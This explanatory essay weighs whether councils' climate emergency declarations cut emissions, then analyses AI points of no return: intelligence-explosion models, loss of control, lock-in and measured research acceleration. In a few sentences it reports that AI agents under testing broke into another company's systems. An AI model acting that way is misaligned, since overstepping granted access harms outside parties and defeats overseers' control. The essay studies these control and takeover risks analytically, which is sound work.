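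British councils' climate plans often lacked the details residents needed to check progress. About a third of councils with 2030 targets had not written or updated a climate plan by 2021. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Environmental law charity calls on councils to match action with rhetoric*, the charity found that many councils had no clear pathway, with milestones and monitoring, to their emissions targets. It also had trouble finding out what councils were doing.

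### From the plan to the pipeline, or the inventory

Canada's climate emergency declaration is the best-known example of one that had no visible effect on the next decision. The House of Commons declared a national climate emergency on 17 June 2019. The next day the government, which had proposed the motion, approved an expansion of the Trans Mountain pipeline, which carries oil from Alberta to the Pacific coast. The pipeline decision had long been in preparation, so it is weak evidence about what declarations do over several years. But it shows that politicians can vote to declare an emergency without feeling obliged to reconsider a large fossil fuel project already under consideration.

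After its declaration, Hoboken, a small city in New Jersey, inventoried its emissions and then wrote a climate plan. The city needed the inventory to judge later whether the plan had worked. Hurricane Sandy had flooded much of Hoboken in 2012, so the city might well have written a climate plan even without the declaration.

Two councils report large cuts in their own emissions. Staffordshire, an English county, says it has halved them. Darebin, the first council to declare a climate emergency, puts its reduction at 71 per cent (Darebin City Council, *Darebin's climate action*). Darebin unanimously adopted a new plan for 2024 to 2030, which more than 1,500 residents and organisations helped to shape, and in 2025–26 it disconnected ten of its sites from the gas network. ICLEI Oceania (2024), part of a network of local governments, knew of only two councils, Darebin and neighbouring Yarra, that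 had replaced their first emergency plan after it expired.

Both councils measured their own success, and some of any cut in a British council's emissions comes from the national electricity grid, which has become cleaner regardless of what councils do. A British council's own emissions are also generally below 5 per cent of its area's total, so halving them lowers that total by less than 2.5 per cent.

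Councils can influence an estimated third of local emissions through services such as planning, housing and transport. If a declaration led a council to cut that third by an extra 10 per cent, the area's total would fall by about 3.3 per cent. That reduction would be worth having but hard to detect among the ordinary differences between areas.

Of the steps that followed the declarations, funding is the least documented. Few declarations mentioned it, and published comparisons of declaring and non-declaring councils don't seem to cover their budgets. Case studies suggest mixed results. In *Potentials of Climate Emergency Declarations for degrowth transformations*, Brokow-Loga and Krüger (2023) studied two German municipalities that had declared an emergency and found that business as usual persisted, alongside some political impulses for change.

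### Why declaring councils may look better anyway

In a simple comparison, emissions seem to have fallen faster in areas with more ambitious councils. Carbon Copy's *Where Ambition Leads To More Action* reports that emissions per person fell by an average of 9.3 per cent between 2017 and 2019 across British areas that aimed for net zero by 2030, compared with 5.9 per cent in areas that aimed for 2050. The charity found the link between ambition and progress plausible but said it could not prove cause and effect.

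The dates make it unlikely that the 2030 targets caused the faster cuts in emissions. Few British councils had declared an emergency before 2019, and most then needed months to write a plan. A target adopted in the summer of 2019 cannot explain why emissions fell in 2018. The areas that later chose a 2030 target were probably already cutting emissions faster. Their residents may have been richer or more interested in the climate, or a large factory may have closed.

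This selection problem can produce a large error. The figures above amount to cuts of about 4.8 and 3.0 per cent a year. If both groups continued at those rates for ten years, emissions would fall by 39 per cent in the first and 26 per cent in the second. Someone who compared them at the end would credit the earlier target with a 13-point advantage, even if the target had no effect on emissions.

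Economists often deal with this by comparing changes instead of levels, a method known as difference-in-differences:

effect = (D₂ − D₁) − (N₂ − N₁)

D₁ and D₂ are the outcomes before and after the declarations in places that made them, and N₁ and N₂ are the outcomes over the same periods in places that did not. If the first group cut emissions by 4.8 per cent a year in both periods and the second by 3.0 per cent, the estimated effect is correctly zero. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the declarations. It fails if something else, such as a large local protest movement, led a council to declare and its residents to change their habits at the same time.

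*Does declaring a climate emergency impact consumer behavior?* (Maennig and Rohde, 2025) applied this method to German districts between 2015 and 2023 and found no significant difference in electric car registrations between districts with and without declarations. A local movement that encouraged both declarations and electric car purchases would probably have made declarations look more effective than they were, so finding no effect is informative. But the study tested only one way a declaration could affect emissions. Residents buy most cars, and prices and national subsidies presumably matter much more to them than a council motion. The study would not have detected emissions cuts that a council made directly, such as by insulating schools.

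The finding fits the experiments on wording, in which the word "emergency" hardly changed what people were willing to do. So if a declaration works, it is more likely to work through the council's own decisions than by alarming the public.

IÖW, a German environmental research institute, surveyed the first German municipalities to declare a climate emergency and found that most had not been very active on climate before (*Kommunen im Klimanotstand*). This counts against the simplest selection explanation, that the councils that declared were already leaders on climate. But only 26 of the 78 municipalities that had declared by the end of October 2019 completed the survey (Hirschl and Pfeifer 2019, *Analyse Klimanotstandskommunen*). The respondents were similar in size to the whole group, but may have been more enthusiastic. Selection may also differ between countries, since many declarations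 elsewhere cited the council's own environmental record.

Even if the newcomers started to act after declaring, the school strikes and protests of 2019 could have caused both the declaration and the action. The German environment agency (Umweltbundesamt, 2022) observed greater effort by municipalities after the declarations. It could not say whether the declarations had caused or strengthened the trend towards earlier neutrality targets, because it had found no list of municipalities with ambitious targets to use for a comparison.

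The effects of climate emergency declarations are hard to measure in Britain because too few councils did not declare one to allow a good comparison. By 2021 about 75 per cent of local authorities had declared an emergency. In London only Conservative boroughs had not, so comparing boroughs there would mostly show differences between parties.

*Crisis as catalyst?*, a 2025 article on cities' declarations, suggests looking beyond such tests of progress and studying the diffuse effects of declarations on institutions. A declaration might, for example, give a climate officer more standing in meetings with the roads department. This seems reasonable to study, and interviews could reveal effects that statistics would miss. But the officer's new standing would help the climate only if it affected a budget or a building.

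### The English reversals

On 1 May 2025 Reform UK, which had promised to "scrap net zero to cut your energy bills", won majorities in 10 of the 23 English councils that held elections. *The Reform UK party's approach to climate change and net zero* (2026), a London School of Economics policy brief by de Quay and Sethi, covers what nine of those councils did next. It leaves out Doncaster, where a Labour mayor and cabinet limit what the Reform majority can do.

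| Council | Emergency declaration | Emissions target |
|---|---|---|
| Durham | Rescinded | Dropped |
| Kent | Rescinded | Dropped |
| Staffordshire | Rescinded | Dropped |
| Lancashire | Kept | Dropped |
| North Northamptonshire | Kept | Unclear |
| Lincolnshire | None | Dropped |
| Nottinghamshire | None | Dropped |
| West Northamptonshire | None | Dropped |
| Derbyshire | None | Unclear |

Seven of the nine dropped their targets, and three of the five that had inherited a declaration rescinded it. The count of seven depends on fine distinctions. North Northamptonshire dropped its 2030 target but still intends to be carbon neutral by 2050. West Northamptonshire is one of the seven, although it also says it is working towards 2050.

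Durham replaced its climate emergency with a "care emergency" in July 2025. Kent's new majority followed that September with a motion objecting to the declaration itself. They claimed that it had committed the council to an "unproven view" that people cause climate change, disadvantaged small local suppliers, frightened young people and prevented proper debate. The first complaint is mistaken, because scientists established long ago that people cause most of the warming. The complaint about debate resembles Mike Hulme's worry about emergency politics, though he does not share the council's doubts about the science.

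The motion also stated, correctly, that Kent had had no discernible effect on the world's climate, but the same would be true of almost any single council, whatever it did.

Many of the promised savings were not cuts to money already committed to climate work. Kent announced that rescinding its targets would save £40 million over four years, mainly from renewable energy projects on council buildings and a switch to electric vehicles, but the council had never allocated funding to these potential projects. Durham identified more than £3 million in energy efficiency and decarbonisation schemes, but it had looked only at schemes without a contract. Derbyshire's net zero and environment budget included savings of just over £1 million, of which only a quarter came from restructuring climate work and most of the rest related to waste.

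Kent's council had planned to cut emissions but had not yet set money aside for much of the work, so in Kent, at least, there was less to cancel than either side implied.

Some of the work also continued under other names. Eight of the nine councils replaced references to climate change or decarbonisation in some documents with terms such as "sustainability" or "energy efficiency". Kent's Net Zero Plan became an Energy Efficiency Plan, and Staffordshire adopted an environmental strategy that it called broader and more practical. A Staffordshire cabinet member said the council did not need an emergency or distant targets to reduce its own impact. That is possible in principle, since an insulated school uses less gas whatever the programme is called, but a council without a target has less reason to pay for insulating the next school when money is short.

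Councils' declarations did not always match their practice on emissions. Kent rescinded its declaration but kept emissions among its key performance indicators. Lancashire kept its declaration but dropped its target and asked its cabinet to stop voluntary carbon reporting.

The reversals have continued since the brief appeared. About 5,000 seats on 136 councils were up for election in May 2026, and Newcastle-under-Lyme and the London borough of Havering reversed course that July.

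### Did the emergency label provoke them?

Four of the five councils that had declared an emergency dropped their targets, nearly the same rate as the three of four among councils that had not. If the word "emergency" had provoked the backlash, the declaring councils should have dropped their targets more often. Nine councils are too few to rule out a modest difference, and reclassifying North Northamptonshire would bring the declaring councils to five out of five. But a majority that had campaigned against net zero clearly did not need an emergency declaration as a reason to drop a target.

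The same figures suggest that a declaration did little to protect a target. Four of these five councils dropped their target despite having declared an emergency. Campaigners might have hoped that a formal declaration would embarrass any successor who tried to abandon the target.

Who ran the council seems to have mattered more. Doncaster also had a Reform UK majority, but under its Labour mayor it kept its declaration and its target of carbon neutrality by 2040. One case proves little, but this one is consistent with the executive's politics deciding the outcome.

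The party's election message also supports this reading. In its leaflets, the party attacked net zero, energy bills and taxes. The leader of West Northamptonshire council, which had never declared an emergency, said net zero had been on the back of every leaflet. Durham's majority also declared a new emergency the same month, which it would hardly have done if it objected to declaring emergencies in general.

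The label may still have contributed to this in a smaller way. It gave opponents a single motion to overturn in public, and Kent's complaints about frightened children and stifled debate would have made little sense against a technical carbon target. The declarations also encouraged councils to choose early dates. By 2021, 73 per cent of England's larger authorities had committed to a carbon neutrality or net zero target for their area, and 38 per cent of those had chosen 2030, two decades before the national deadline. Early targets are easier to attack as expensive and unfunded, which is how West Northamptonshire justified abandoning 2030. But West Northamptonshire had adopted its 2030 target without declaring an emergency, so councils did not need the label to set an early date.

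The emergency movement as a whole may also have helped build national support for a party opposed to net zero. Comparing councils cannot test that, because voters everywhere had heard the same emergency language.

Commitments backed by national law survived best. The leaders of Derbyshire and Staffordshire said they would meet their legal obligations on emissions, and North Northamptonshire tied its remaining work to the statutory target for 2050. De Quay and Sethi take this as evidence of how much the Climate Change Act matters to local progress. The act does not set a net zero target for each council, so it constrains them indirectly, but a council cannot vote to repeal it.

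Researchers could now reverse the earlier comparison by testing whether emissions fall more slowly in councils that rescinded a declaration than in similar ones that kept it. National statistics would show total emissions in each area, but researchers would need councils' reports to measure the councils' own emissions. A recent survey found that 92 per cent of local authorities produced such reports, although they had no legal duty to do so. De Quay and Sethi want the government to make standardised reporting mandatory.

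## Whether AI has points of no return

People who warn about advanced AI also say that the time left to act may be short. In September 2026, prominent researchers and executives cautioned that the chance to act could disappear if AI begins to improve itself (Olson, 2026, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*). Such warnings often combine three claims that each need their own evidence: AI progress may start to accelerate by itself, people may lose control of AI systems, and whoever holds power at the time may keep it for good.

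### Acceleration, loss of control and lock-in

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. In the supposed feedback loop, better systems do more of the research, which produces still better systems sooner. This loop is why many leading researchers believe AI will change the world more than any earlier technological revolution, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). The threshold is the point at which the loop is strong enough for progress to keep speeding up without extra researchers or computing power. Passing it would not in itself be irreversible, because the acceleration would end if the loop weakened again, though nobody could unlearn the discoveries.

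Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot readily regain it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for such a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Five months later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

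The feedback here is growing dependence. As people hand more research and supervision to AI, they understand less of it, so they rely more on AI to check AI. The threshold would be the last moment when someone could still notice and correct a problem. Loss of control is irreversible by definition, so a system that escapes but that engineers shut down the next day does not count. An observer could therefore be sure that control was lost only after attempts to regain it had failed.

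Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a version with no sharp threshold in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, and people have less leverage to object. This would not require AI to rebel or any single year to look decisive. The process would have amplifying feedback and persistence, but perhaps not a threshold, the third property that Abrams and colleagues require of a tipping point.

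Power could become locked in if a lead in AI brought money and influence that were then used to extend the lead. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and 18 others warn in a paper that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and so severely erode checks and balances within and between states. GovAI, a research organisation on AI policy, summarises the paper in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* The point of no return would be a lead that nobody could challenge, because other people could then no longer take power back. Values could become fixed in the same way. A regime that no longer needed human officials or soldiers would not have to worry about them refusing orders, and might keep enforcing its founders' values after the founders died.

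These outcomes are connected, but one could happen without the others. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of people losing control. But gradual disempowerment could happen at today's pace of progress, and a dictator could use perfectly obedient AI to lock in power. Researchers have measured acceleration more closely than loss of control or lock-in, and faster AI progress is only weak evidence that people would lose control.

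### A date that depends on a small number

One equation shows why forecasts of an intelligence explosion differ so much:

dA/dt = k·A^(1+ε)

Here A is the level of AI technology, k is its initial growth rate and ε describes the feedback. If ε = 0, A grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. If ε is positive, the percentage rises as the technology improves, and if ε is negative, it falls. The threshold for self-sustaining acceleration is therefore ε = 0.

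Suppose that A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year. For any ε other than zero, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − 0.5·ε·t)^(−1/ε)

If ε is positive, the bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(0.5·ε) years, and A becomes infinite. That takes 10 years if ε = 0.2 and 20 years if ε = 0.1. A never becomes infinite if ε is zero or negative.

| ε | A after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 2.6 | 9.3 | 58 |
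| 0 | 2.7 | 12 | 148 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 3.1 | 32 | Unbounded |

After two years, the highest value is less than 20 per cent above the lowest. An index with an error of 10 per cent either way could not distinguish even those two cases, although one leads to a slowdown and the other reaches infinity within the decade.

The exponent also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose one developer starts 20 per cent ahead of another. If ε = 0, the lead stays the same. If ε = 0.2, it grows to 45 per cent after five years, and after nine years the leader's technology is about nine times as advanced as the other's. If ε = −0.1, the lead shrinks to 13 per cent after ten years. So the claim that modest leads become decisive depends largely on the claim about acceleration. It also depends on the follower being unable to copy or steal the leader's methods.

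No real technology becomes infinite, so the equation must fail at some point. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can become unbounded in finite time only if the generation time, the time for one pass through the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the worked example with ε = 0.1, the first doubling of A takes 16 months, each later doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and the hundredth takes about 12 hours. But training a large model takes three months or more, according to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026).

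If each generation of models doubles A and none can arrive in under three months, the acceleration in this example stops after about 24 doublings. From then on, A grows sixteenfold a year, and a year of progress at the original rate takes about two months. That would come close to an intelligence explosion as the GovAI paper defines it, which is years of progress compressed into months or less. It would not meet the stricter definition some economists use, which requires AI capabilities to become infinite in finite time.

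### When the loop would sustain itself

Those economists are Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They break the exponent into parts that researchers could measure, using elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent. In their baseline model, better algorithms affect later discoveries in two ways. They change how hard the next discovery is, usually for the worse, because people find the easy ideas first. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself if

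s + c·d > 1

where s is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, c is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability, and d is the effect of capability on discovery. The left-hand side corresponds to 1 + ε in the equation above.

If s is 0.4, c is 0.8 and d is 0.9, then s + c × d is 1.12 and progress accelerates. If c falls to 0.6, the sum is 0.94 and the percentage growth rate declines. Cunningham and colleagues report that s alone is well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so progress accelerates only if AI's contribution raises the sum above 1.

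Completely automating AI research would therefore not guarantee an explosion. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one, but Cunningham and colleagues show that it might not if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. A shortage of data or of computing power for experiments could also weaken the loop, as could research tasks that require judgement AI lacks. The elasticities can change over time, so an acceleration might not last. AI progress could fall back below this threshold without anyone intervening, whereas a system that has crossed a fold keeps moving towards its new state unless something reduces the forcing.

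The loop might also make AI very good at optimising AI research benchmarks without improving it much at other economically valuable work. Progress inside AI companies would then speed up, with much less effect outside them.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a related model, which uses a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. If the number exceeds 1, each improvement leads to enough further improvement to more than offset the rising difficulty of research. The number depends on how the research loop is organised and need not pass 1 at any particular level of capability. Progress can therefore be rapid below this threshold, and a developer can cross it before any acceleration is visible.

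Cunningham and colleagues also used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, to estimate roughly when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. They calculated that each extra point would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9 per cent per point since the launch of coding agents. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain, compared with the fourfold gain required. They conclude that AI's effect on its own research is still too weak to sustain acceleration but has been getting stronger, and they stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain.

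Other estimates differ on how far away the threshold is. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas 15 per cent is less than double 9 per cent. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) argue from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automated AI research.

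### How fast Anthropic is speeding up

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in 2026 that AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. The GovAI paper cites this as evidence of rapid automation, but the figure is hard to convert into a rate of progress. If AI did that 26 per cent instantly and people still did the rest one step after another, a project would finish only about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 per cent, it would finish ten times as fast, so most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which may also be the hardest. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio* reports that Anthropic distinguishes running an experiment that people have defined from deciding which research goals are worth pursuing.

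In August, Anthropic did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were no longer capturing improvements, Benzinga (2026) reported. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a more independent estimate after its researchers had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate.

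*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express) gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance, and thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies.

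Projections differ greatly across that range. In the worked equation, if feedback alone multiplies the growth rate by m in one year, growth becomes unbounded 1/(m − 1) years later. The remaining time is ten years for m = 1.1, two and a half years for 1.4, just over a year for 1.9 and about six months for 2.9. None of these is a forecast, because AI assistance did not cause all of the acceleration and Anthropic's other inputs were growing too. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can greatly change when things happen.

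METR's finding is the best public evidence that AI has sped up AI research, but outsiders cannot check most of it. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

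Staff who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, The Indian Express reports. If they were right, something else was limiting the speed-up in progress to a factor of two, but they may have overestimated. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, partly because earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. METR also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated.

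AI progress could double in pace and still be below the threshold. If AI gives research a large boost while the company also adds staff and computing power, progress speeds up, but below the threshold it would stop speeding up once the company stopped adding them. A company could test this by keeping its staff and computing power constant for several generations of models, but none has a commercial reason to do so.

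The GovAI paper goes further than these measurements and estimates that, if nothing gets in the way, progress would become ten times as fast in about a year and a half, so that a year's work would take about five weeks. According to Exame, the paper says the newest systems are probably approaching the turning point. But Diario TI notes that it also describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and does not treat an explosion as inevitable. In the worked equation, a tenfold acceleration in 18 months would leave only two more months before growth became infinite. The estimate can therefore describe a phase of rapid progress, but the trend cannot continue for long afterwards.

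### The sceptics and their critics

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but thinks people draw the wrong conclusion from it. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, he distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which it plans and builds its successor by itself. Weak recursion occurred when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron and when railways carried the materials for new railways. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. He suspects that human researchers specified many of METR's "well-specified tasks".

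He also points out that training is only one use of computing power. Companies have greatly expanded the computing power they use to run models, including for designing experiments and generating data. An acceleration that a company sustains by buying more chips is not self-sustaining. But the distinction between weak and strong recursion does not settle whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, because in the model that Cunningham and colleagues use, AI that only assists people can still push the sum above 1. The distinction is more useful for judging whether people can keep control, since people who still choose the goals and check the results have a chance to intervene.

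The most developed case against explosive change is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a new method affects the world only after people have built products with it and organisations have changed how they work, which usually takes decades. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a capable system becomes dangerous largely through the access people give it, and that familiar measures such as monitoring, restricted permissions and circuit breakers can keep it under control.

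Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, but weaker for AI research, because AI companies can use a new model as soon as it works. The break-in at Hugging Face also happened during testing, before slow adoption could have protected anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that isolating the tests better is the kind of ordinary safeguard they recommend.

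Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that a system cannot improve itself recursively unless it can improve its hardware and test itself thoroughly in the real world. Both requirements would slow self-improvement, though software can keep improving for some time on existing chips. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

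Sceptics of an explosion may still expect rapid change. Naam expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with nearly any other technology. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice, since AI already exceeds human ability in many respects and will probably keep improving. A government may therefore need to prepare for very capable AI whether or not progress becomes self-sustaining, and an explosion would mainly reduce the time it had to do so.

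### Company levels as policy benchmarks

AI companies define capability levels at which they promise to evaluate a model further or add safeguards. These are policy benchmarks, like the 1.5 °C limit. A company chooses the level, judges whether a model has reached it and decides what to do next.

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began giving customers access but reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. "Critical" meant that the model was dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. It did not mark a point of no return, since the restrictions would then have been pointless.

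Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed this threshold. Both judgements can be correct, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger.

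It may also be unclear when a model has reached a level. Shortly before METR's findings appeared, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Ball. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the company's policy and METR's report and thought Anthropic had already met the definition, Mowshowitz records. Unlike the temperature at which an ice sheet becomes unstable, a company's definition can be clarified or changed.

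A benchmark can still be useful if it makes people act in time. But the public could easily mistake a company's chosen capability level for a physical threshold, as some participants in climate negotiations did with 1.5 °C. Some people would then panic when a model reached that level, and others would feel safe below it. Feeling safe may be the more dangerous mistake. The reproduction number in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* is not tied to any level of capability, so a company could keep every model below its chosen level and still cross the threshold for self-sustaining progress.

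### How AI thresholds differ from climate thresholds

Climate scientists can check their estimates against the past. The Greenland ice sheet probably collapsed during an earlier warm period, which gives them a rough idea of the temperature required. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion or a permanent loss of control to machines, so researchers have to extrapolate from the history of other industries and a few years of AI progress. Any AI threshold is therefore much less well known than climate thresholds, for which a range of 1.0 to 3.0 °C can count as fairly well known.

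Climate scientists also all express thresholds in degrees of warming, even though they disagree about where those thresholds lie. AI researchers can choose between benchmark indices, the length of tasks a model can complete and the share of research that AI performs, and one of these can rise without the others. Cunningham and colleagues call AI capabilities notoriously difficult to measure, and the fall in METR's estimate from 1.9 to 1.4 shows how much the choice of models matters even within a single index. Temperature records are public, but much of the best evidence on AI belongs to companies that have commercial reasons to withhold it.

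AI changes much faster than ice sheets do. Ritchie and colleagues estimate that the Greenland ice sheet could survive an overshoot of its threshold for thousands of years, which leaves time for people to notice and respond. If one cycle of the AI feedback loop takes three months, four cycles pass before a government that needs a year can respond. The GovAI paper warns that developments could arrive faster than society can adapt. That concern resembles rate-induced tipping, in which no particular level is critical but the system cannot keep up with the rate of change. On that view, slower progress would help even if AI eventually became just as capable, and the paper's proposals include a speed limit on capability growth.

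The last and most hopeful difference is that people can stop building AI, whereas an ice sheet that has crossed its threshold may go on melting long after emissions end. If every developer stopped training new models, the loop would stop too, provided people still controlled the systems they had already built. But existing models would remain, and users would keep finding new ways to use them.

Stopping is a collective problem, however. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic has said that it would slow down or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, and that a halt by one company would only change who leads. The climate talks faced the same free-rider problem. As with climate change, nobody knows where the threshold is, and in Barrett's theory such uncertainty normally prevents cooperation. But only a handful of companies work at the AI frontier, and small groups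 in Hurlstone and colleagues' experiments cooperated fairly well when they could see one another's contributions. Companies cannot yet see one another's training runs, so GovAI recommends developing the tools to verify an agreement before an agreement is needed.

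## How warnings of losing control of AI have been used

Since September 2025, scientists, campaigners, AI company staff and chief executives have publicly warned that people may lose control of AI. They have asked governments for bans, shared limits or the means to slow development, and some have set a date. Governments have replied mostly with meetings and voluntary measures. AI companies have made the most concrete changes so far, revising their own plans after AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026.

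### An agreement by the end of 2026

In September 2025, two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and former IPCC vice-chair Jean Jouzel. The call urges governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026 and to have enforcement in place by then.

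Red lines are policy benchmarks, because people would choose them by negotiation. The organisers' examples include bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on systems that copy themselves without human authorisation, and on systems that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of them. The organisers leave the final choice to scientists and diplomats.

The end-of-2026 deadline has a looser basis than the climate deadlines that researchers derived from carbon budgets. The organisers cite an expert forecast that AI might become able to spread by itself across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027, shortly after the deadline. But they do not calculate what the world would lose by waiting another year, saying only that there could be "less room, both technically and politically".

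Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, less than six weeks before it, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking them to begin discussing a common framework, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He was speaking at the end of an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* describes the summit's result as a political appeal, not an agreement, and says there is no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing.

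The organisers had also suggested an easier target for 2026, a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement by willing ministers that invited or launched negotiations. Governments have come closer to that. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that by November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for control of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed a separate Paris Call for AI Security, but signing either call does not open treaty negotiations.

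A General Assembly committee did pass a Russian-sponsored resolution on AI that month, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions, but it was on a different subject. CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026) reports that the resolution promotes wider access to AI and opposes monopolies.

That vote points to disagreements between governments that a deadline cannot remove. Participants in the organisers' workshops kept naming the same six unacceptable risks, including loss of control, but people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation tells Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, that governments disagree deeply over what makes AI dangerous, particularly between richer and poorer countries. Many poorer countries fear being left without AI. UN bodies began to discuss autonomous weapons in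 2013, and negotiators recently extended their talks on those weapons to 2028. Fifteen months was therefore very little time to reach an enforceable agreement on AI as a whole.

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres now wants governments to develop the framework within a year. The new deadline would fall about eleven months after the old one. The new goal is also weaker, since his technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, says the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. In 2019 Guterres said the climate's point of no return was hurtling toward the world, but in Bridgetown he gave no date for disaster and said the aim was not to "spread fear".

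Two leaders at the summit suggested ways to act without a global treaty. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the right to switch off any AI system her government buys. Macron's idea resembles the trade penalties that can sustain cooperation when nobody knows where a threshold lies. Mottley's proposal would protect a country from AI systems it had bought, but not from an attack by someone else's AI.

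### A ban with conditions instead of a date

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outsmart people. The signatories want the ban to last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be developed safely and controllably and "strong public buy-in".

The group sought support from across the political spectrum. AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, including Prince Harry and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon. The total later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

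A ban of this kind has no deadline that can pass and make its supporters look wrong. Its weakness is that it's unclear when it should end, because nobody has defined how many scientists make a consensus or how to measure public support. Mike Hulme similarly complained that climate emergencies would be hard to end.

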